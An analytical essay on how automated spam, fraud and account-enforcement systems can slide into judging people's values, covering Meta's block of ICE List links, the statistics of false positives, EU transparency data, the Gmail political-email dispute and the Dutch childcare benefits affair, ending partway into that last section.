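# When Automated System-Health Enforcement Turns into Judging People's Values

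## What system-health enforcement is and how it can come to judge values

Online services, banks and public agencies use automated systems to find and block, hide or remove spam, fraud, break-ins and fake accounts. In January 2026 Facebook stopped people from posting links to ICE List, a crowdsourced website that names employees of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and related agencies. The notice they saw read, "Posts that look like spam according to our Community Guidelines are blocked". According to Engadget's *Meta blocks links to ICE List, a Wiki that names agents*, a spokesperson for Meta, Facebook's owner, instead cited the company's privacy policy, which bars users from disclosing personally identifiable information.

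The notice cited the health of the service, while the spokesperson cited the privacy of named people. Political pressure was a third possible explanation. TheWrap's *Meta Blocks Instagram and Facebook Users From Posting 'ICE List'* noted that the Trump administration had pressed technology companies to restrict efforts to identify immigration agents. All three look the same to the person trying to post, because in each case the link does not go up.

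A *system-health rule* is justified by the need to keep a service working, and limits load, spam, fraud, intrusion or fake accounts. A *value rule* restricts people because of what they believe, say, are or approve of, whether or not anyone states the rule openly. Value rules can be legitimate (a published ban on praising terrorists is one example), but a hidden rule is harder for people to argue about than a published one. The *enforcer* is the filter, company, agency or AI agent that applies a rule and imposes the penalty.

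The two kinds of rule are hard to separate because the ordinary vocabulary of system health is full of judgments. Spam is "unwanted" mail, but recipients disagree about which mail they want. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* calls spam "a broad term" for content designed for sharing in "deceptive and annoying ways", and whether content is annoying depends largely on the reader. "Inauthentic" presupposes a view of what a genuine person's account looks like, which may not fit someone who writes under a pseudonym for safety. "Risky" is a forecast about people who may have done nothing yet, and it depends on whose losses the forecaster counts.

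"Abusive" can mean flooding a server or insulting a person. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) describes a Twitter post from October 2021 that looked forward to the chief executives of three oil companies facing capital punishment for genocide. Twitter removed it within seconds as abuse. Its policy made some allowance for wishes of harm voiced in outrage, and Grimm dryly infers that rapists and child abusers, but not oil executives, counted as legitimate targets. That distinction is a judgment about who deserves outrage.

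### From signal to appeal

Most automated enforcement systems collect signals, turn them into a score, compare the score with a threshold, apply a penalty, send a notice and sometimes offer an appeal.

A signal is anything the system can measure, such as messages per hour, complaints from recipients, the age of an account, repeated text or the destination of a link. No system measures spam itself, so it relies on a *proxy*, a signal that stands in for what the rule targets, such as complaints in place of spam. Meta's current rule, *Spam*, forbids posting "at very high frequencies" and allows restrictions on slower accounts that post repetitive content or show "signals of inauthenticity". These are sensible proxies because spammers depend on volume, but protesters and fundraisers need it too. In late 2023 the campaign group Human Rights Watch asked the public for evidence of online censorship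 concerning Israel and Palestine. Dozens of users then reported that they could not repost, like or comment on the request, which the platform had flagged as "spam". Instagram also removed comments in which people passed on the group's email address. Spam runs also involve many accounts posting one address in a short time, so the choice of signal could have produced this result without anyone having looked at the politics.

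The next step is scoring, which *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) divides into matching and prediction. A matching system reduces each upload to a short digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of known items. After the mosque attack in Christchurch in March 2019, Facebook used such methods against copies of the attacker's video and blocked about 1.2 million of 1.5 million uploads in the first 24 hours. A predictive system assesses new material using a model trained on a large set of examples that people have labeled as, say, offensive or not offensive. The model learns the statistical patterns that go with each label. The value judgment in a matching system is the decision to put an item in the database, where an auditor could in principle find it. Predictive systems spread that judgment over thousands of labels, each reflecting an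 annotator's working definition of abuse. If annotators tend to read one group's slang as hostile, the model will score it as hostile, and the reason won't be visible in the code.

Somebody has to decide how high a score must be to trigger a penalty. A lower threshold catches more violators but also produces more *false positives*: people, messages or accounts that are penalized although they did not break the rule. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but they cannot determine from the data how many innocent people it is acceptable to silence to catch one spammer. The usual measures are precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of violations the system catches. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms reported to the EU for the second half of 2025.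 Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, while X reported 99.8% and 98.7%. These figures are self-reported, and it is doubtful that the platforms were all measuring the same thing, since YouTube's recall was 0.15% for user content and almost 100% for advertisements.

Penalties may be hard, such as removal or a ban, or soft, such as a warning label or a lower place in the feed. A *reach restriction*, which users call a shadowban, is a soft penalty in which the service leaves an account or post up but hides it from search, feeds or replies, often without notice. People who do not know of a penalty cannot contest it. Values can affect the severity of a penalty, as when one kind of offender gets a warning and another gets a ban for the same conduct.

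The notice should tell the user which rule applied. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give reasons for most restrictions, but Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content". When a platform labels a post as commercial spam, the user can therefore lose both the post and the explanation, even if the label is wrong.

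Appeals should reveal errors. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own channels, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. That 30% is not the error rate for all decisions, since people with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal, but it is still a lot of reversals. Appeals can also fail as a procedure. Twitter limited Grimm's first appeal to roughly the length of a tweet and rejected it three days later on a form that nobody had filled in. After a second appeal went unanswered for three weeks, Grimm gave up and, with one click on a red button, withdrew the appeal, admitted the violation and deleted the post. A reviewer who shares the rule writers' outlook may also uphold a value judgment without noticing it.

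### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts and 1% of them are abusive. That 1% is the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are violations before any filter acts. A detector catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It makes 9,500 correct flags (95% of 10,000) and 9,900 wrong ones (1% of 990,000), so slightly more than half of the accounts it flags are innocent.

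Nothing is broken here. The detector classifies about 99% of all accounts correctly, and a company could truthfully advertise that figure. The trouble is that innocent accounts outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1, so a small slice of the innocent is as large as nearly all of the guilty. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of violations caught and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

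*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *f* is about as large as *b*, as in this example, roughly half of all flags are wrong even if the detector misses almost nothing.

Another group of 100,000 users might have the same 1% rate of abuse but a false-positive rate of 3%, perhaps because they write in a language that was rare in the training data or share links in bursts.

| | Whole service | Group |
|---|---|---|
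| Accounts | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Abusive accounts (1%) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags (95% of these) | 9,500 | 950 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 3% |
| Wrong flags | 9,900 | 2,970 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 51% | 76% |

Three out of four flagged members of the group did nothing wrong. The detector flags 3.9% of the group and 1.9% of users overall, so someone who sees only these totals may conclude that the group is twice as abusive, even though the example assumes that its rate of abuse is the same as everyone else's. If the service then trains its next detector on past flags, the new detector will learn the same error.

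Real detectors may do much better than this. To reach Facebook's reported 96% precision with the example's base rate and catch rate, a detector could wrongly flag only about one in 2,500 innocent accounts. Companies can also improve precision by screening only accounts that already look suspicious, because the base rate is higher among them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the company's case most favourably by stating that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. But 0.1% of every 100 billion items is 100 million, so the statement would be true whether Meta made very few mistakes or tens of millions. The figure also covers all content, most of which was never a candidate for removal, and doesn't show which users the errors affected.

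### Unequal effect, proxies, widening and pretext

When people complain that a filter judged their values, they may mean any of four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

*Unequal effect* means that penalties fall on one group more often than on another, whatever the cause or intention. Showing it requires rates, so a researcher must know how many people in each group were active as well as how many were penalized. The best comparison is between false-positive rates, because a higher penalty rate might simply reflect more violations. Counts of complaints don't provide these rates. Of the 1,050 cases of suppressed content that Human Rights Watch documented on Facebook and Instagram in October and November 2023, 1,049 supported Palestine and one supported Israel. The group had asked for cases of any viewpoint, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, but the cases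 came mostly from people who answered its call, and it warns that they do not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. The report is good evidence that Meta removed a great deal of peaceful speech, but it offers little evidence of how often Meta removed comparable speech supporting Israel.

Whether enforcement relies on a proxy is a question about how it works, and the cases to look for are those where the signal or the harm occurs without the other, such as high-volume posting by real people with no deceptive purpose, or organised complaints against a sender who broke no rule. A trial that changes only the signal is better evidence. If the same message goes through at ten posts an hour but not at a hundred, the volume caused the block. Nearly every filter relies on proxies, so finding one does not in itself show wrongdoing. The important question is whether the enforcer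 checks how well the proxy tracks the harm and for whom it fails.

*Widening* happens when a rule or category comes to cover more than the harm that first justified it. Dated versions of a rule can provide evidence of this, and Meta publishes a change log. An early version of its spam rule targeted "commercial spam" and named false advertising, fraud and security breaches as the harms. A revision replaced this with "spam", meaning content designed to deceive or mislead users to increase viewership, though it still referred to mass distribution "for commercial gain". The present rationale drops the commercial motive and adds content meant to "overwhelm" users. The clause on slower accounts with "signals of inauthenticity" is also a later addition. As written, the rule now more easily covers a political campaign with nothing to sell. Meta explained at the time of the first change that parts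 of its policy had not kept pace with newer methods of fighting spam, which is plausible. It also moved hacking and phishing to a separate section, which narrowed the spam rule in that respect. The log records only changes in wording, so showing that enforcement widened would require samples of posts removed before and after those changes. A category can also widen without any change in its wording, as experiments on judges have found.

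The gravest charge is *pretext*, in which the enforcer gives a system-health reason for a decision made on other grounds. The strongest evidence of the real reason is internal, such as emails, instructions to staff or testimony. Outsiders usually have to rely on odd timing, shifting explanations and exceptions for favoured users. The ICE List block has some of these features. The site's creator said links had circulated on Meta's services for more than six months before the block, and Engadget noted that Meta did not explain why it acted when it did, or whether its privacy rule covers names that people publish on their own LinkedIn profiles. Even so, the spam notice looks more like a wrong label than a pretext. Meta's spokesperson openly gave the privacy ground instead of defending the spam one. The notices also differed between apps, which suggests stock messages attached to a single block.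 According to TheWrap, Threads showed only "Link not allowed" and Instagram showed a message about restricted activity. The public facts leave open whether Meta cited the privacy rule to hide that it was yielding to the government.

### The matched-pair test

An outside tester can look for viewpoint judgment with a *matched-pair test*, which submits two cases with the same conduct but opposite viewpoints or identities and checks whether the enforcer treats them alike. For example, two new accounts might post the same kind of links at the same hours and rate, one supporting a ban on abortion and the other opposing it. If the filter repeatedly stops one and passes the other, volume and account age cannot explain the difference, because they are the same for both accounts.

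A single pair of test accounts proves very little, since filters are noisy. Suppose the true false-positive rates are 1% for one side and 3% for the other, as in the arithmetic above. A hundred pairs would yield on average one flag against three, a gap that could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 800 pairs. Running 1,600 test accounts on a social network breaks most rules against fake accounts, so a good detector may remove them all.

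Matching is also difficult. Fresh accounts have no history, followers or opponents, but a real account can lose reach because opponents report it in large numbers. A test with fresh accounts will miss bias that comes from these complaints. It will also miss harm that comes from differences in conduct. If one community shares links in bursts and another does not, a test that holds burstiness equal removes the cause of the harm. A filter that suppresses both sides of a dispute will pass the test, even if its owner has decided that the whole subject is unwelcome. A positive result shows that viewpoint affected the outcome, but not that anyone intended it, because a model trained on skewed labels would behave in the same way.

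### The scale of enforcement in Europe

The largest public record of such decisions is the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, where platforms must file their statements of reasons. In one 180-day period in 2026, it received about 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms, or about 21 million a day. The platforms described 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

Most of these decisions have nothing to do with anyone's opinions. Kieran Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, an independent tally of the same data, shows that a few marketplaces dominate, with Google Shopping alone delisting hundreds of millions of products a month. The eight large social platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied filed about 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. Grimm counts roughly 500 million decisions a month across all platforms in the same period, which would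 put the social platforms at about a fifth of the total. Grimm's count includes more than 20 million account suspensions and 10 million terminations a month, most of them by Meta.

The automation figure is questionable. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their periodic transparency reports but marked none of their statements in the database as fully automated. X marked practically all of its statements as manual even though it made the decisions on the day the content appeared, which the researchers call implausible. YouTube's totals also disagree, since it reported about 30 million removals of user content on its own initiative under its terms but filed about 170,000 corresponding statements. The duty to give reasons does not cover deceptive commercial bulk content, so some of the clearest spam enforcement may never enter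 the database.

The record also does not separate system-health rules from value rules. The Commission says that 99% of platforms' decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms rather than removing content reported as illegal. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) examined the seventeen categories from which a platform must choose when it files. Fourteen name a kind of harm, but none of these is called spam; the nearest is scams and fraud. The other three include "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", the most reported category in the database. Any breach of a platform's rules also violates its terms, so a platform can nearly always choose this label truthfully without naming the rule it applied. A researcher who finds a removed political post under this label cannot tell from the database whether the platform objected to the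 volume of posting or to the message. Ranucci and colleagues also used a language model to test how the categories fit 447 policy documents, but the model agreed poorly with their human annotator, and they base their argument mainly on the published list.

### Spam rules as commercial choices, and the case for strong filters

In *The Power of Spam Policies*, Carlon (2024) argues that spam rules escape the scrutiny that speech rules attract. Platforms defend their removal of hateful or violent posts in the language of human rights, and scholars and courts hold them to it. With spam rules, a company instead decides what competes unfairly for its users' attention. Carlon quotes the scholar Finn Brunton's definition of spam, "the use of information technology infrastructure to exploit existing aggregations of human attention", and observes that it could cover nearly everything on today's internet,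 including the advertising that pays for the platforms. On this view, platforms separate spam from business largely according to their own interests.

There is good evidence for Carlon's claims that the rules are vague and that the EU's duty of explanation has a gap for spam. Carlon's main example is weaker. Spam was the ground Meta invoked most often in the removals that Human Rights Watch collected, but frequent misuse of a rule in a self-selected set of cases does not show a commercial motive. Human Rights Watch blamed heavy reliance on automated tools, the policy on dangerous organisations, and deference to governments. Carlon replies that choosing cheap, error-prone tools is also a commercial decision. That seems right, but it amounts to a charge of neglect rather than deliberate exclusion.

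*Custodians of the Internet* (Gillespie, 2018) gives a less suspicious account of how values enter moderation. Every platform must moderate, because an unmoderated one would be untenable, and a small team with a shared outlook usually writes the rules. Users who resemble the team rarely notice these rules, while drag queens, sex educators and human rights activists repeatedly run into them, even if no one on the team wants to exclude them.

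The case for strong filtering starts from the same necessity, as Digg's recent history shows. Digg, a site where users vote on links, relaunched in early 2026. On 13 March its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, announced deep staff cuts, and the site closed its open beta. Singh, reporting for Reuters, describes an "unprecedented" influx of AI agents and automated accounts that undermined the site's voting. Mezzell argued that a community platform loses its foundation once people cannot trust that its votes and comments are real. Digg had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors, according to Chowdhry in *Digg*. Mezzell also conceded that the company had failed to establish itself against existing rivals, so bots were not the only cause.

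Fraud strengthens the case for automated filters, because a missed violation can harm a victim. Meta says it removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, and took down 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres. Human reviewers handling complaints one at a time could not do that. Weak filters also silence people, since every fake vote on a site like Digg pushes down something that a real person chose. These are strong reasons to keep the filters on, and Carlon does not propose switching them off. The complaint that hardly anyone outside the company can check what it counts as spam applies just as much to a necessary filter.

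## Gmail's spam filter and American political email

American political campaigns raise much of their money by email. Republicans have complained for years that Gmail sends their appeals to the spam folder and delivers Democratic ones to the inbox. Google says the filter responds to senders' conduct and recipients' wishes, not party. Much of the dispute is about what counts as spam. Researchers found a large gap between the parties in how often Gmail marked their emails as spam during the 2020 election. The courts dismissed a Republican lawsuit, and in September 2026 Google opened a special program for political senders.

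### From consent to complaints

Spamhaus compiles lists of spam sources that mail providers use for blocking. Its *The Spam Definition and Legalization Game* (2003) is an early statement of the usual definition of spam, "Unsolicited Bulk Email". An email is unsolicited if the recipient has not given verifiable permission for it, and bulk if the sender is mailing substantively identical text to many people. Spam must be both, which excludes a stranger's personal note and a newsletter the reader agreed to receive. Spamhaus still sums this up as "it's not about content, it's about consent". The University of Oregon's *The working definition of spam* explains that the definition deliberately ignores content, partly to deflect the charge that blocking spam suppresses free expression. Political and religious mail can therefore be spam, even though a tasteless advertisement that the reader signed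 up for is not.

Defining spam by consent is about as pure a system-health rule as anyone could write, but a mail provider can't easily apply it. Gmail can't tell whether a reader ticked a box on a campaign's website or the campaign bought the address from a broker. CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, notes that many large providers therefore define spam as "mail our users complain about", which spares them from arguing with senders about permission. This definition replaces a fact about past dealings between sender and reader with a record of how the reader feels now. People press the spam button because they never signed up, forgot that they did, can't find the unsubscribe link or have come to detest the sender.

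Modern filters combine three kinds of evidence: authentication, sender reputation and complaints. Authentication establishes who sent a message. Under SPF, a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and under DKIM it adds a cryptographic signature. Both let the filter attach a history to a domain, though neither shows whether anyone wants the mail. That history is the sender's reputation. Part of it comes from spamtraps, which are addresses that no person uses and that nobody can have signed up. Mail to a spamtrap suggests that the sender harvested or bought the address, so these traps measure consent fairly directly. Filters consider complaints as a rate, and Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* show senders the percentage of their messages that recipients manually mark as spam.

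### How dislike gets into the score

Suppose two campaigns each email 100,000 Gmail users, with the same software and with addresses that all came from sign-up forms. Some recipients are still hostile, because people change their minds and opponents sign up to watch. Friendly recipients mark one message in 1,000 as spam, and hostile ones mark one in ten. If 1% of campaign A's list is hostile, A gets 99 complaints from friendly recipients and 100 from hostile ones, a rate of 0.2%. If 3% of campaign B's list is hostile, B gets 97 and 300, a rate of 0.4%. With a ceiling of 0.3%, the figure Google now sets for verified political senders, the filter penalizes only B, even though it uses no party labels and 97% of B's recipients are friendly.

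The penalty then spreads. Reputation belongs to the domain, so one group's dislike of B's mail may send B's next message to spam for friendly readers too. Few of them check their spam folder, so few will move it back to the inbox. If the filter also learns from the text of messages, it starts to penalize other senders who use phrases and links that are common in B's mail.

Careless sending makes this worse. A campaign that buys addresses reaches more strangers, some of whom will be opponents. If Gmail's users leaned toward one party, the other party would get more complaints even if both bought addresses from the same broker. Opponents can also complain in bad faith, which becomes easier once automated agents can file the reports.

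A filter can therefore apply the same rule to every sender and still affect them unequally. Even if complaints and sending practices fully explain the gap, as Google says, some users could still be judging political views when they mark emails as spam, though Google itself would not be.

### The study of the 2020 election

The best-known measurement is *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022), from North Carolina State University. The researchers created 102 email accounts, 34 each at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They signed the accounts up for mail from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates, and collected 318,108 emails between July and November 2020. In the 66 accounts that the team left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican mail and 8.2% of Democratic mail to spam. Outlook filtered more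 mail from both parties, 75.4% of Republican mail and 95.8% of Democratic mail. Yahoo's spam rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic mail than for Republican mail.

People often misquote the Gmail result. EmailTooltester, a site that reviews email services, wrote that Republican candidates' messages were "59.3% more likely" than Democratic ones to land in the spam folder. The gap was actually 59 percentage points, and Republican mail was about eight times as likely to go there.

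Republican and Democratic emails might simply have differed in ways that matter to a filter. To check, the researchers used propensity score matching. For each email *i* they estimated

*e*ᵢ = Pr(*Z*ᵢ = 1 | *X*ᵢ),

where *Z* is 1 if the email came from the side that the service filtered more and *X* is a set of the email's features. They then paired emails from opposite parties with nearly equal scores and discarded those without a partner. One round of matching used ten features of form, such as length, readability, words in capitals, links and images. Six further rounds used the vocabulary of different topics. At Gmail the gap stayed above 40 points in every round.

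The smallest gaps hint at the cause. Gmail had sent almost all Republican mail about Lindsey Graham, South Carolina and the "radical left" to spam, and matching removed most of that mail because Democrats rarely wrote on these subjects. If the filter had learned to treat the phrase "radical left" as a sign of spam, it would have been filtering on something close to a viewpoint. But Graham was then running for re-election to the Senate from South Carolina, so the filter may equally have been flagging a few heavy senders whose mail used those words.

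The study could not tell these apart because the matching left out the sender's reputation. The only sender attribute the team had was the address of the server that delivered each email. They ignored it, reasoning that both parties used large marketing companies whose servers no filter would block entirely. That reasoning is sensible for servers, but filters also score domains and links. According to a news report excerpted by Election Law Blog, Google also objected that the study used a small sample and old data and did not account for which candidates had used Google's recommended tools for bulk mail. The objection to the sample size is weak, since the results barely varied between accounts, but the one about bulk mail tools is serious.

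The researchers wrote that affiliation "appears to play some role", but that they had no reason to believe the companies had tried to influence voters. They suggested that the filters might have learned from voters who marked campaign mail as spam, as in the example above. If Republican mail simply looked more like spam, Outlook and Yahoo would probably not have filtered more of the Democrats' mail. Liberal bias at Google would not explain the tilt at Microsoft and Yahoo either. It seems more likely that the three filters weigh different signals and learn from different users, though the data do not prove this.

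The team used another 36 accounts to test whether users could change the filtering. Reading all the mail had almost no effect, but moving it between folders five times over several weeks made a large difference at Gmail.

| Gmail test accounts | Democratic mail in spam | Republican mail in spam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59 points |
| After moving all inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% | 30 points |
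| After moving all spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% | 5 points |

Gmail's filter adjusted when a user expressed a preference. But WinRed, the main Republican donation platform, says in *GOP Unity Forces Google to Back Down* that Gmail kept filtering campaign mail even after Republican staff had repeatedly moved it to their inboxes. Each of these tests used only four Gmail accounts, and WinRed may be describing a different period, but the study does not support its claim. At Outlook, moving mail out of spam hardly helped. The larger problem is that most people never touch the spam folder, so what they see depends on the default, which other people's choices help to set.

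### The election commission and the courts

Later in 2022, Google asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, whether it could run a free, nonpartisan Gmail pilot for candidates and party committees. Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022) reproduces the question. For participants' emails, Gmail would rely mainly on direct feedback from each recipient instead of its standard spam detection. The FEC approved, and the pilot ran from September 2022 to the end of January 2023. Android Central's *Gmail starts pilot program to exempt political emails from spam filter* quotes the commission's description, which says users would keep receiving a sender's messages until they opted out.

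Under this design, one user's dislike of a campaign's emails no longer keeps them out of another user's inbox. But every user must receive at least one message from every participating campaign and reject the unwanted ones individually, which is much of the work that spam filters exist to save.

In January 2023 the FEC also dismissed a complaint from three Republican committees, which argued that Gmail's filtering amounted to an in-kind contribution to Democrats. The FEC could reject this argument without finding that the filter treated both parties' mail alike.

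The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022, accusing it of sending RNC email to spam because of the RNC's views. The case tested Section 230(c)(2)(A) of the Communications Decency Act, which shields an online service from liability when it voluntarily and in good faith restricts material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the US Constitution protects that material. When the district court first dismissed the suit, in 2023, it held that Google may filter spam, including marketing email, as "objectionable" under this provision. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quotes the passage.

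The provision's protection depends on the provider's state of mind. A filter's unequal effect on the parties does not remove that protection by itself, but the provider could lose it if its stated reason for filtering was a pretext, because that rules out good faith. The RNC therefore needed evidence of motive, and it relied on timing. According to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*, the RNC alleged that the diversions stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more mail than before. It also alleged that it had targeted people who had recently engaged with its messages, and that Google's figures put its spam rate within the suggested limits.

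The last point is weaker than it sounds because readers seldom complain about mail already in their spam folder, so a heavily filtered sender can show a low complaint rate. The timing is harder for Google to explain, though a company that closely examines a sender's mail after a lawsuit may find and fix an unintentional fault. Judge Daniel Calabretta called the RNC's claims "pure speculation, lacking facts from which the Court could infer animus". The court dismissed the amended suit in July 2024. According to Goldman, it rejected Google's Section 230 defense this time but still found that the RNC had not made out its claims.

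The RNC lost its appeal on 16 January 2026. The appeals court held that California's old rules for common carriers such as railways fit email poorly, and that the RNC could not sue under the state's civil rights law because it was not a Gmail user or a prospective one. It rejected a negligence claim partly because a duty of care toward senders "would risk deterring beneficial spam filtering activity". It also refused an injunction because, by the RNC's account, the problem had stopped in 2022. The court did not have to decide whether the filter was biased against Republicans to reach any of these holdings. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the evidence of partisan bias was never credible and that Republican mail may simply have looked more like spam.

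TechFreedom, a think tank that filed a brief supporting Google, argued that courts are not equipped to second-guess filters that rely on constantly changing probabilities. That is a fair worry, but a sender whose suit fails at the outset never sees the internal records that might prove bad faith.

### The WinRed warnings and the trade commission's letter

The dispute resumed in the summer of 2025, when Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, found that Gmail was putting warning labels on emails with links to WinRed. According to Townhall, a conservative site, the firm sent emails that were identical except for the donation link. The version linking to WinRed went to spam with a warning, while the one linking to ActBlue, the Democratic donation platform, went to the inbox.

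This is better evidence than the 2020 study on one point, because it shows that the link caused the difference, but it does not show why. The filter may have responded to the party that a WinRed link identifies, or to the record of everyone who has used WinRed links in bulk mail. A third version of the email, with a Republican donation page on a domain with a clean record, would have helped to separate these explanations.

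SURBL, a Dutch company that lists domains found in spam, had put WinRed on its abuse list. *Google Promises Change After ‘Abuse List’ Labeled GOP Emails ‘Dangerous’* (Le Mahieu) quotes a later letter in which a Google executive wrote that this listing, "combined with other signals", produced the label. Krebs (2025), a security journalist, asked SURBL and an Estonian firm, Koli-Lõks, what their spamtraps had caught. Both said WinRed mail hit the traps far more often than ActBlue mail, and Koli-Lõks recorded a nearly fourfold increase in WinRed hits in the last week of July 2025. SURBL's chief executive said the company did not care whether mail was political or selling Viagra, only whether it landed in traps.

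This is the strongest evidence for Google's side, because spamtrap hits, unlike user complaints, cannot reflect a recipient's dislike of a party. But the figures count hits, so a platform that sends more mail will collect more of them even if its lists are no worse. They also date from 2025 and cannot explain what Gmail did in 2020. WinRed says that more than 7,000 campaigns share its platform, so careful campaigns may have been penalized for lists that careless ones bought. Democratic fundraisers also send mail aggressively. The newsletter data4democracy found that the people who give in response to Democratic fundraising spam are overwhelmingly elderly, among them an 85-year-old in Ohio who had made more than 7,800 donations.

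WinRed makes the more serious charge that the blocklists had labeled Republican content "pro-Trump political warmongering". A record with those words would be direct evidence that someone was judging views, but WinRed does not say where the label appeared.

On 28 August 2025 Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, wrote to Google's parent company. His letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), warned that partisan filtering of comparable messages might be both unfair and deceptive, and could lead to an investigation. He offered thin evidence: a New York Post story about the WinRed warnings, comments from two Republican committees, the RNC's lawsuit and a leaked video of Google executives upset by Donald Trump's election in 2016. He did not mention sender reputation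 or spamtraps.

Google stopped using SURBL's data, which emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire* treats as a surrender of technical accuracy to political pressure. The FTC's part in the decision is uncertain because Google may have acted before the FTC's letter. Horton (2025) reposts a New York Post report that Google dropped the list after the newspaper's enquiry of 13 August, and SURBL had agreed by 20 August to delist WinRed. Google said that its own protections were the most effective way to protect users, but also that it had acted after taking WinRed's concerns "very seriously". Some pressure clearly mattered, even if it came from WinRed and the New York Post rather than the FTC.

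The letter is troubling whatever it achieved. The FTC's chairman serves a president whose campaign backs WinRed. If such an official can get a filter to ignore a signal that counts against the president's party, a system-health rule becomes a value rule, imposed from outside, and nobody could detect this by reading the filter's code. Techdirt's *FTC Chair Ferguson’s Ridiculous Crusade* argues that the letter misunderstood both the First Amendment and the FTC's authority. The Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* replies that a few companies hold unaccountable power over political communication, even if the filters were only reacting to senders' behavior. Both points are sound. But the remedy for unaccountable power would be audits that either party could check, which a warning from one party's official does not provide.

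Most later audits have either come from Republicans or not measured cause. In March 2026 a group called Inbox.GOP reviewed more than 12,000 emails and reported a serious bias against Republican fundraising mail. According to Townhall, the group also showed Gmail flagging a WinRed link as dangerous months after Google had dropped SURBL, which suggests that the "other signals" still counted. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell of two periods in 2025. They estimated that Republicans lost 142,126 first-time donations because of filtering at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The $117 million total works out at about $820 per lost donation, so it depends heavily on how Ellis and Powell valued a new donor. In the summer period, first-time donations fell 75% below normal across all three services.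 If the estimate is right, a simultaneous fall at three competing companies points to something they shared, such as a blocklist or the senders' own conduct, more than to a decision inside Google.

### Google's program for political senders

On 17 August 2026 Google announced on a help page that political senders could apply for verified status from 8 September. According to Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, senders must register with the FEC or a state or local election authority, pass identity checks and keep their spam rate below 0.3% over 14 days. However, this may not amount to a bypass. CaptainDNS, in *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails*, interprets Google's documentation as promising neither a place in the primary inbox nor an end to filtering, and says that a sender over the spam limit risks a seven-day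 suspension or permanent removal.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026), a republished New York Times story, quotes Democratic strategist Kenneth Pennington, who thought Google appeared to be placating "a false, bad faith narrative" from Republicans. Google described the program as a way to connect people with mail they want. No public evidence establishes Google's motive. The terms are the same for both parties, but they favor candidates over nonprofit advocacy groups. According to NGP VAN, which sells campaign software to Democrats, nonprofits organized under sections 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) of the tax code do not qualify, however political their work. Candidates on either side of the abortion debate can therefore enroll, but these nonprofits cannot.

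Amanda Elliott, a Republican strategist, called the program a "put-up or shut-up moment" that might show whether Republican mail goes to spam because of party or because of poor practice. The program could rule out complaints as the explanation if verified senders from the two parties have similar complaint rates but their mail still reaches the inbox at different rates. But if Republican senders break the 0.3% limit more often, the program will not show why, because the limit counts clicks on the spam button without distinguishing people who never signed up from those who signed up and now strongly dislike the party.

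## Welfare fraud detection in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits affair, or *toeslagenaffaire*, grew out of an effort to protect a public fund from fraud. The tax authority, which pays the benefit, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayment. The cabinet resigned over this in January 2021. Some of the checks relied on a model that gave applicants a higher risk score if they were not Dutch citizens. Amsterdam later built Smart Check, a model for its own welfare office that was meant to avoid such bias, but abandoned it after a live pilot in 2023.

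### What the risk model scored

The Dutch state reimburses part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, and about 583,000 households receive this benefit. It pays in advance, usually before anyone has checked the claim, which leaves the fund open to abuse. In one notorious scheme, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The tax authority therefore had a real system-health reason to check claims more closely, and politicians had been pressing it to do so since 2011.

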